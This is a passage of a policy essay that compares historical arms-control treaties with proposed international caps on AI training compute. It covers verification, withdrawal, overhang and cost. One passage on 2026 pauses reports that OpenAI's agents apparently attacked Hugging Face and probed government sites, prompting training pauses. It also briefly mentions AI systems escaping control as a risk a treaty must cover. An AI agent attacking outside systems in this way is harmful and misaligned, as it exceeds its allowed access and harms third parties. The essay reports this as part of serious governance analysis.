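START I set a schedule of falling warhead limits. When the two sides exchanged data in 1990, each had more than 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each had to come down to 9,150 within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 7,950 within five and 6,000 within seven. The later steps applied without further negotiation or ratification. The United States and Russia both met the last deadline, in December 2001. Later reductions depended on new treaties.

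| Treaty | Warheads allowed to each side | Final deadline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000 | December 2001 | On-site inspections, data exchanges and open telemetry |
| START II (1993) | 3,000 to 3,500 | January 2003, later moved to the end of 2007 | START I's system, with additions |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 | December 2012 | None of its own |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 | February 2018 | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and notifications |

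START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, a change that Schelling's argument about stability supported. The ban would have been expensive for Russia, which kept most of its warheads on such missiles. Russia would have had to scrap those missiles and build hundreds of single-warhead ones to reach the new ceiling, while the United States could have kept multiple warheads on its submarine missiles.

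The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and made its entry into force depend on American approval of 1997 agreements that clarified the ABM Treaty. Moscow wanted the limits on missile defence to last as long as the limits on missiles, because a smaller missile force is easier for a defence to stop. The US Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

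By then the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty, which was about two pages long. It did not define a deployed warhead, require either side to destroy anything, or provide for inspections. Its ceiling applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, much as the 1930 tonnage ceilings had taken full effect on their last day. The two sides relied on START I's inspections until that treaty expired in December 2009, then had no inspections for fourteen months until New START took effect.

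Warhead numbers kept falling through these interruptions. The United States reached the Moscow Treaty's range in 2009, more than three years early, and Russia was retiring old Soviet missiles faster than it could replace them. Both governments largely wanted the reductions that the treaties recorded, and the treaties' inspections let each confirm what the other was doing. The treaties are therefore weaker evidence that a ratchet can force a government below the level it would choose.

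### How fast a compute cap would have to fall

The ceiling fell 74 per cent, from 6,000 warheads in December 2001 to 1,550 in February 2018, an average cut of about 8 per cent a year. Part of the fall came from New START's lower count for bombers. Counting the sixty American bombers in the earlier example by START I's rules would turn 1,550 into 1,910 and lower the average cut to about 7 per cent a year. Counting missiles by START I's rules as well would lower it further.

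A compute cap has to fall faster simply to stand still. If developers need only 1/g as much compute each year to reach the same ability, the cap must shrink every year by

required cut = 1 − 1/g

With the threefold yearly gain estimated for algorithms, g is 3 and the cap must fall by two-thirds a year.

| Case | Average cut per year |
|---|---|
| Warhead ceilings, 2001 to 2018 | 8 per cent |
| The same, with bombers counted as under START I | 7 per cent |
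| Compute cap, if efficiency triples each year | 67 per cent |
| Compute cap, if efficiency rises sixfold each year | 83 per cent |
| Compute cap over three years, if progress slows as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues | 39 per cent |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a compute cap would have to fall as far in fifteen months as the warhead ceiling did in sixteen years to hold effective compute constant. The last row assumes that the cap also freezes the compute available for experiments, in which case the required cut would shrink from 52 per cent in the first year to 26 per cent in the third. If efficiency kept tripling and the cap fell by only 8 per cent a year, a capped run would have 21 times its original effective compute after three years, compared with 27 times if the cap never moved.

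Governments may accept a falling compute cap more easily than warhead cuts, because they would be giving up future gains rather than weapons they already own. A state that cut its warheads ended up with a smaller force and had to pay to dismantle missiles and fill in silos. If a compute cap falls only as fast as efficiency rises, developers can still train models as capable as before, and nobody has to destroy any chips.

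But the cap would soon become hard to verify. Starting at 10^24 FLOP and falling by two-thirds a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues begin monitoring, in a little over four years. Below that, inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips, a task comparable to counting rifles as well as missiles under START.

### What a compute clause would have to specify

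To lower a ceiling, the parties would first need an agreed way to measure efficiency. Inspectors could, for example, train a reference model each year using the best approved methods and record how much compute it took to match a fixed score. The parties would have to agree in advance on the test, the training data and the size of the model, which matters because the gain from a method varies with scale. They would also need to replace the test when models began to score near its maximum. The measurement would miss methods that laboratories kept secret, so it would probably understate the gain.

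The interval between reviews matters more for compute caps than it did for ships. If efficiency triples yearly, it rises by about 30 per cent in three months and 243-fold in five years, roughly the interval between the naval conferences of the 1930s. Even the yearly review in Miotti's draft allows a threefold gain between reviews. Negotiators who considered 10^24 FLOP dangerous with current methods would therefore have to start the year with a cap of about 3.3 × 10^23.

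The treaty must also settle what happens if the parties disagree at a review. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either country could veto the technical body's emergency change and restore the old limit, which would keep getting weaker as algorithms improved. The treaty could instead follow START I by including a schedule of cuts, which would take effect unless the Council agreed to suspend them. A country that wanted to hold the cap steady would then need the other's consent. However, if algorithms improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the cap would become steadily stricter.

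Either way, the adjustments could not wait for ratification. Russia's parliament took more than seven years to vote on START II, and tied its approval to a dispute over a different treaty. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would increase about 2,000-fold in seven years.

For an upward trigger, the first question is what counts as evidence. In 1938 the clause required an oversized ship, but the parties had only Japan's silence. A compute treaty could state whether a non-party's refusal to admit inspectors to a large data centre is a trigger by itself. If it were, any country that valued secrecy could set off escalation without training a forbidden model. Otherwise, a secret training run would probably finish before anyone could prove it had begun.

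Deciding how large a response to allow is harder. In 1936 Britain could reasonably answer foreign submarines with more destroyers, and the other parties could build in proportion. People who want a compute cap because they fear the AI system itself would see a second forbidden model as a second danger, not as a balance to the first. A government worried mainly about its rival's military strength would want to match the rival's model, as the battleship powers matched each other's guns. The drafters would have to choose between these views. They could, for instance, let parties respond to a non-party's run by cutting off its chip supply, but exceed the cap themselves only under joint supervision.

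The waiting period has to suit the speed of training. Three months was short compared with the three or four years it took to build a battleship, so a party lost little by keeping to the limit while it consulted. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, well before a three-month consultation ended. But escalation would also be harder to reverse, because copies of a trained model might survive a decision to delete it, whereas a navy could scrap a ship. This is a reason to require consultation before any party starts a larger run, even if the wait lasts only days.

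## Ceilings observed without a treaty in force, and how ceilings ended

Governments can observe a ceiling after its treaty expires, or if the treaty never takes effect. Under reciprocal restraint, each side announces that it will keep to a number for as long as the other does. Neither has a legal duty to continue, but each is restrained by knowing that if it exceeded the ceiling, the other would be free to do the same. The United States relied on this arrangement with the Soviet Union for about nine years after SALT I expired, and with Russia for the last three years of New START.

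### SALT I and SALT II

SALT I's Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before the negotiators had finished SALT II. A few days earlier, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance declared that the United States would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement if the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and Moscow issued a matching statement. The Carter administration treated Vance's statement as a declaration of policy and so did not ask Congress to approve it.

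Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote. He said the United States would observe the terms if the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran for president, yet in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

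A promise not to undercut a treaty binds a country less than a duty to obey it. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to cut its launchers and bombers from about 2,500 to 2,250. It never made that cut, because the treaty was not in force, but it did not build much above its old total either.

The best evidence of restraint comes from submarines. Under SALT I's cap on submarine tubes, the Soviet Union had to retire an old submarine for each new one. By the mid-1980s Soviet shipyards had cut the sixteen-tube missile compartments out of more than a dozen Yankee-class submarines, where American satellites could see the work. In 1985 the new American submarine Alaska would have raised the American count of MIRVed missiles from 1,190 to 1,214, above SALT II's limit of 1,200. Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older submarine, the Sam Rayburn, which brought the total down to 1,198. These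 sacrifices were real but small, since the Sam Rayburn was 21 years old and the Yankees carried shorter-range missiles than their replacements.

### Reagan's decision of May 1986

The Reagan administration meanwhile accused Moscow of breaking its commitments over the SS-25 missile, encrypted telemetry, and a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, and this one stood far inland. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

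On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that he would base decisions about American forces on the Soviet threat, and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". SALT II would have expired five months earlier even if the Senate had ratified it. The United States did not cross the limit until 28 November, when the air force put its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service. The 131 bombers and 1,190 MIRVed missiles made a total of 1,321, against a ceiling of 1,320.

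Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being. In the data it exchanged for START in 1990, it listed 744 land-based MIRVed missiles, below SALT II's 820. The American breach therefore did not set off the race its critics had feared. This may be weak evidence of how much the ceiling had restrained Soviet forces, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce them by then and the two governments were negotiating deeper cuts.

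### New START after 2023

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in New START on 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The two sides had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia then stopped exchanging data, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits until February 2026. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, withheld its own data in return and also stayed within the limits.

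Neither side could check the other as well as in the 1980s, because New START limited warheads and the inspections used to count them had stopped. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit in 2024 and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. A few extra warheads would not have changed the military balance, but without inspections American officials could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

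In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so this would again have been reciprocal restraint. The United States had not formally accepted the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

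If there was such a deal, nothing came of it. The Moscow newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that since the expiry the two countries have had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations, for the first time since the 1970s. In the newspaper's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (August 2026), a source said that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

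The United States did not want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Donald Trump says he wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and that China insists the other two make large cuts first. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that France said in March it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which it plans to enlarge. The American and Russian demands would both bring in countries with little reason to accept a limit.

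Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the failure on what Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) translates as America's "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant the stored warheads and empty tubes that would let the United States expand its deployed arsenal quickly. Russia has an interest in blaming the United States, but some evidence supports his account. A 2025 American budget law set aside $62 million to prepare submarine tubes for additional missiles, and barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired.

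In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and asked for urgent talks. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no numbers. With no inspections or data exchanges, outsiders cannot confirm that either the United States or Russia is still below 1,550.

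### Notice, emergency and expiry

Governments have left ceilings by giving notice, citing an emergency or letting the term run out. Some agreements allowed more than one of these.

| Agreement | Rule for leaving | How states used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Any party could end it for all five with two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936 | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 |
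| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and left in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The United States gave notice in December 2001 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months' notice on the same grounds, or expiry after ten years with one extension of up to five | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |
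| Finke's proposed compute limit | Four months' notice on similar grounds, or expiry after five years with a possible two-year extension | Not in force |

Japan did not have to give a reason for withdrawing. Its notice obliged all five powers to meet within a year, and the conference that followed produced the second London treaty without Japan. The long notice period also gave the powers time to prepare before the limits ended. Japanese designers were already working on the battleship that became the Yamato, and Britain laid the keels of two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed.

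A state invoking an "extraordinary events" clause must say that events have endangered its supreme interests, but it judges this for itself. The United States cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile small states when it left the ABM Treaty. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. Ten years later it claimed that it needed only that one day to complete its withdrawal. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal as valid. The clause required both countries to give reasons for leaving but did not keep either of them in.

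Letting a treaty expire is the easiest way to leave it because a government only has to do nothing. Extending it requires both parties to agree, so either one can let it lapse.

Finke would deliberately set his limit on training compute to expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Finke recommends settling the conditions later because nobody can yet define adequate safety precisely, and he compares this to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on cuts.

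He sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest builders have needed about that long to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outside country began one. This reasoning does not cover a member that already has the chips, because that member could exceed the limit within hours of the notice period ending. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, and he cites the relative success of the Washington treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936.

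Finke also sees a weakness in a fixed end date, because developers who expect the limit to lapse can use its last years to prepare to expand. The American government's funding for submarine tubes is a small example of such preparation.

### What the navies built after 1936

The table counts capital ships by the date their keels were laid, for the five powers that signed the Washington treaty.

| Navy | Begun from the signing in 1922 to the end of 1936 | Begun from January 1937 to August 1939 |
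|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 7 |
| United States | 0 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 1 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

The five navies began twice as many capital ships in 32 months as in the previous fifteen years. They also began eight large aircraft carriers, five of them British. Part of this building was delayed demand, because many of the battleships that the halt had kept in service were over twenty years old by 1937.

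German rearmament and Japan's invasion of China in July 1937 also contributed to these orders. Governments would probably have ordered many of the ships even without the building halt. The still larger American programme after 1941 is poor evidence of pent-up demand from the halt, because the country was at war.

The halt also reduced the capacity to build battleships. With few orders for heavy guns and armour, British firms had closed plants and lost skilled workers, and in 1938 the Admiralty had to buy armour from Czechoslovakia. The first of the new British battleships took almost four years to complete. However, the new ships were several knots faster than most of the ones they replaced, because during the halt engineers had improved boilers and turbines for cruisers and for older ships that were being rebuilt.

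### Whether a compute cap would store up a surge

People who expect AI capabilities to jump after a pause use the term "overhang" for the unused capacity that builds up during it. Chips would become faster and more plentiful and algorithms would improve, so a developer could train a far more powerful model soon after the limit ended, leaving others little time to adjust.

The size of the jump would depend on what the treaty limits. Suppose the largest run before a cap used 10^26 FLOP, the cap held all runs to 10^24 for five years, and the number of chips doubled every year. When the cap ended, the largest possible run would be 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 3,200 times the size of a capped run. Without a cap, if the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, they would have reached about 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP, about a hundred times the largest run possible after the cap. In this example, the cap leaves AI development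 well behind where it would have been, but the remaining growth happens in one step.

A cap on chips would lead to a much smaller jump when it ended, because the extra chips would not exist. The shrinking of Britain's armour industry suggests that a long limit on production could even slow the recovery of production afterwards. Algorithms would still improve during the cap. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would spread the jump over time, but only if the parties are still cooperating when the limit ends.

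### Pauses and pledges in 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. In July, OpenAI had found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported a broader pause in September. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

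Neither company made its pause depend on the other's or held itself to a numerical limit. The pauses were more like an air force grounding a type of aircraft after a crash until engineers find the fault.

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown in developing advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This promise was reciprocal, but it concerned evaluators' access and did not slow any company's AI development.

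Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, then signed a voluntary accord with the White House that does not cap compute. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The American and Chinese governments are talking as well. Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) reported their first AI dialogue in September, and Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) reported an agreement to meet again by November. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a channel for the governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and says he expects them to share methods for testing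 models before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

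The dialogue has not yet set any limits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that competition would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

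Reciprocal restraint would be harder to start for compute than it was for missile launchers in 1977. Vance and his Soviet counterparts could keep to a number because negotiators had already agreed on that number, on what counted as a launcher, and on how each side would monitor the other. The United States and China have no such agreement on compute.

The Soviet–American agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war is a closer precedent for the incident channel. It did not limit either arsenal, and Kommersant lists it among the few agreements still in force. SALT I followed eight months later, but the two governments had already been negotiating numerical limits for almost two years when they signed the 1971 agreement.

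## Saving money as a reason for caps

Governments that sign arms treaties often say they want to save money. A stronger claim is that rivals agree to ceilings when they cannot afford an arms race, and keep them only while that remains true. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, came close to this view during the failing Geneva talks of 1927. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he argued that reason and each country's economic position were the real limits on navies, and that treaty limits were welcome but not necessary.

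### The slump of 1921

The three largest naval powers were in recession when Hughes made his offer in November 1921. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that output fell that year by 9.7 per cent in Britain and by more than 8 per cent in Japan. Hughes told the delegates, in a speech that the US Senate later printed, that without an agreement "the race will continue so long as ability to continue lasts".

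Britain also owed the United States a large war debt. Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that in a naval race the Americans would outbuild Britain and might demand harsher repayment terms. Newspaper owners who usually supported the navy campaigned against government waste, including battleships. When Lloyd George appointed a new navy minister in 1921, he told him to cut spending and, if necessary, to tell the admirals to go to hell.

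Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō had won approval for the building programme himself, but he complained that the country's wealth had not grown to match and that he was at his "wit's end". Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister that November, told parliament that the Washington conference would let Japan reduce military spending and keep a small surplus.

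The United States could afford the race better than the others, and President Harding at first wanted to finish the 1916 programme. Congress was less willing, and overwhelmingly passed Senator William Borah's resolution calling for a conference to reduce naval spending. Hughes agreed not to fortify Guam and the Philippines partly because he believed, correctly according to The National Interest, that Congress would never pay for the bases.

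Expense could make a government lower its aims without a treaty. Before the First World War, Britain tried to keep a navy equal to the next two largest combined. Hall writes that the Admiralty gave up this standard in 1909, partly because Britain had neither the money nor the shipyards to match Germany and the United States together. But Britain kept racing Germany. The 1922 treaty gave the powers a way to stop building without falling behind a rival that continued.

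### What the 1930 treaty saved

The stock market crash of October 1929 strengthened the case for cutting government spending. Most politicians at the time believed that cuts would restore prosperity, and Dingman writes that naval limitation seemed the easiest way to make them.

President Herbert Hoover gave two estimates of what the London Naval Treaty would save the United States over six years. In his April *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930), he put the cost of new ships under the treaty at $550 million to $650 million. He compared this with the $1.4 billion to $1.75 billion needed to match Britain at the fleet sizes discussed in Geneva in 1927, and claimed a saving of up to $1 billion. In his July *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty* (1930), he used the existing American programme as his baseline and claimed a saving of over $500 million. That is about $83 million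 a year, or a quarter of the navy's usual budget in the 1920s.

Both estimates depend on Congress paying for ships that it had been slow to fund. Hoover said in April that it was "hopeless to expect public support" for the amount of building the Geneva figures implied, so much of the larger saving was money the country would not have spent. The next table shows how little the United States had built. It covers ships begun or funded between January 1922 and early 1933, and comes from a Navy Department report reproduced in *The New Deal Yard, 1933-1937, Part 2*.

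| Navy | Ships | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 168 | 520,845 |
| France | 200 | 508,330 |
| Japan | 188 | 483,262 |
| United States | 74 | 330,890 |
| Italy | 147 | 298,971 |

The treaties saved the United States less than Hoover claimed, because Congress set a lower limit on the fleet than the treaties did. In 1932 the American fleet stood at 65 per cent of its treaty limit, and the Japanese fleet at 95 per cent. The Navy Department wanted more ships, so it had a reason to make the American position look weak, but the gap is large.

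Money was not everyone's main reason for supporting the treaty either. In his newspaper column *Calvin Coolidge Says, August 28, 1930*, the former president wrote that the chief motive was to prevent competition in building and that saving money was secondary (Coolidge, 1930). He was defending the treaty, but he had spent his presidency cutting budgets and had little reason to play down the savings.

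### Warships as public works

By the mid-1930s many politicians had come to believe instead that governments could revive their economies by borrowing and spending. In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million of a $3.3 billion public works programme to build 32 warships. Navy Secretary Claude Swanson claimed that 85 per cent of the money would go to labour and that every state would benefit. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, had rejected a resolution for a bigger navy in 1932, but its leaders soon changed their minds because shipbuilding created jobs.

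Shipyards badly needed the work. In *Ship Shaping*, a study of the navy's purchases in these years, Carroll (2024) finds that only six of the 54 private yards that had served the First World War effort were still active in 1933. Until 1936, more of the money for new warships came from recovery funds than from the navy's regular budget. Members of Congress traded votes for contracts in their districts. To keep a Charleston yard busy and satisfy its South Carolina supporters, the navy ordered a gunboat that was of little use in the Pacific.

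The United States built warships to create jobs without exceeding its treaty ceilings, because its fleet was far below them. Congress required ships funded by the recovery programme to stay within the limits of the 1930 treaty. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 authorised about a hundred more ships. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that the Act approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength and did not itself provide any money. The ceiling had become a target, and supporters of a larger navy could present it as the minimum the country should have.

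Japan had almost no room left in its budget. Takahashi, finance minister again from 1931, revived the economy with borrowed money, much of it spent on the army and navy. He then tried to hold military budgets down, and he was still in office and arguing for restraint when Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. The cost of a race did not keep Japan in the treaty, because the officers who wanted naval equality were willing to pay for it and the ministers who objected could not stop them.

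Dingman concludes that by 1936 reviving the economy mattered far more to politicians than limiting navies. That explains why few governments tried hard to save the treaties, but not why Japan left, since its navy cared more about Japan's rank among naval powers than about jobs.

### Strategic budgets after SALT I

Cost had less influence on SALT. The Pentagon spent roughly $7 billion a year on strategic forces from 1972 to 1976, while prices rose by more than a third, so real spending fell. But real spending had been falling since the early 1960s, when the United States was buying its first large force of missiles in silos and submarines. Laird's request for new weapons in 1972 suggests the administration did not see the agreement mainly as a way to spend less.

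The clearest saving came from the ABM Treaty. The United States had considered a missile defence system with as many as twelve sites, but after the treaty it finished only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months, in 1976. Congress had nearly refused to fund the system in 1969, so the administration, like Hughes, gave up something it might not have been able to pay for.

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed a full defence against Soviet missiles, mainly because the Soviet Union could cancel its effect by adding missiles. He estimated that the defence would cost $40 billion, but said the United States would gladly pay that and more for a shield that worked.

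Ceilings on launchers also left governments free to buy more expensive ones. American spending on strategic forces more than doubled between 1980 and 1985, while both sides broadly observed the SALT limits. Soviet spending is harder to judge because the published budgets were false. The CIA later estimated that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown after the mid-1970s, but it attributed this partly to industrial problems.

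Strategic forces took only about a tenth of the American defence budget in 1972, so even a deep cut to them would have saved much less than a cut to conventional forces. By contrast, an earlier battleship race had threatened to take up a third of Japan's state budget.

### Soviet economic crisis, START I and the CFE Treaty

The case that saving money motivated arms limits is strongest for the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. The CIA estimated that defence took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet national output, against about 6 per cent in the United States, and the price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to move resources to civilian industry. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union and cut the armed forces by 500,000 men, whatever NATO did.

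Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts in December 1988, three months before the CFE negotiations opened. Economic pressure therefore led to Soviet cuts before any treaty, and the treaty then added NATO's smaller cuts and made the Soviet ones harder to reverse. Tanks and their troops cost far more than missiles, so the CFE Treaty supports the claim that states accept caps to save money better than START I does. The START talks began in 1982, before the worst of the Soviet economic crisis, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want fewer missiles, including fear of Reagan's planned space defences.

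Disarmament could also cost more than a poor country could pay. Russia missed its deadline for destroying tanks beyond the Urals partly because it lacked money. In late 1991 Congress approved up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and dismantle their weapons, and it continued the programme for two decades. The United States thus paid for part of the destruction that START I required.

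Russia's later behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether poverty kept it in the treaties. Its economy grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1999, and it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, as one would expect if poverty had kept it in. But its forces in Europe were by then below its overall ceilings, so it did not suspend the treaty to make room for tanks it could newly afford. It also signed New START in 2010, while planning to spend about 20 trillion roubles on weapons over the next decade, and stayed within the limits as it replaced its missiles.

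### What four companies spend on data centres

Most of the money for AI computing power comes from private companies that expect to earn it back. In October, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had planned to spend about $640 billion. Most of this goes on data centres and chips, though Amazon's share also pays for warehouses.

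The table shows the four companies' combined figures for the first nine months of each year, taken from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the same months of 2026, possibly because he includes leased equipment.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $257 billion | $497 billion |
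| Cash from operations | $402 billion | $498 billion |
| Spending as a share of that cash | 64 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

Investors have begun to object. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing third-quarter results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion from outside investors. Bank of America estimates, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies will reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they will have available for it.

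Unlike battleships, data centres bring in revenue. Google's quarterly cloud revenue rose by 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's by 39 per cent to $46 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Katō's problem in 1921 was that Japan's wealth had not grown with its naval spending. These companies' income is growing, though more slowly than their spending, so they are not yet in his position.

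### Who would gain from a cheaper race

Some shareholders might welcome a cap if they thought companies were overspending only because they feared one another. A company that cut back alone could lose customers to its rivals. Hughes made a similar point about navies when he said that no power should have to make sacrifices alone. American companies could break competition law by agreeing among themselves to spend less, so they would need a government to impose the limit. Developers who cannot afford the largest clusters might also favour a cap, since it would stop richer rivals from outspending them. Households whose electricity bills rise when data centres are built nearby might favour one too.

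The opponents would be richer and better organised. Nvidia and other chip makers would lose sales, as would builders and power companies. Cloud companies with more customers than they can serve would lose revenue, and lenders would worry about repayment. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Towns that expect jobs and taxes from data centres would probably lobby as the shipyard towns did in the 1930s.

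The savings also depend on the kind of cap. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 290,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $9 billion, roughly 1 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Buildings, power and experiments would add to that, but a limit on each training run would still leave most of the spending in place, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. A limit on the total number of chips would save far more money, but companies would also lose far more revenue. The drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues both limit each run because they are meant to reduce danger, so they offer little to anyone who mainly wants to spend less on the race.

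If AI revenue disappointed investors, companies could cut spending without a treaty, as Britain did when it lowered its naval standard in 1909. Governments might then find it easier to agree to a cap, because few companies would want to build beyond it. The cap would save little money at first, and whether it held would become clear only when investment recovered.

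## Where compute differs from counted weapons

Battleships, missiles and tanks served military purposes, belonged to governments and lasted long enough for a rival to count them. Compute differs in each of these respects, and critics of an AI treaty think the differences make arms limitation the wrong model. Some of the differences do undermine the model, but others mainly make a cap more expensive, and a few features of compute make it easier to limit than a fleet was.

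### A training run leaves a file

A ceiling on weapons limits how many a state holds, so a state that goes over can destroy the excess while its rival watches. A training run is an event that produces a model file, which its owner can easily copy. A government that admitted to an illegal run could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

A compute cap also largely fails to control a model once it has been trained. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so controlling chips becomes much less effective once training ends. Developers released an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 after 14 months, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the internet although Meta had tried to restrict access. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments might need export controls on models trained with more than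 a set amount of compute, as well as on chips.

States have limited events before, as in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of individual nuclear tests. A state could not unlearn what it learned from an illegal test, but it still had to build and deploy the weapon, which gave its rival time to respond. A developer can use a model as soon as training ends. This difference seriously weakens one part of the treaty model, the assumption that a state can correct a breach after someone finds it. A compute agreement would have to prevent illegal runs by monitoring chips, which are a countable stock.

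### Chips with civilian uses

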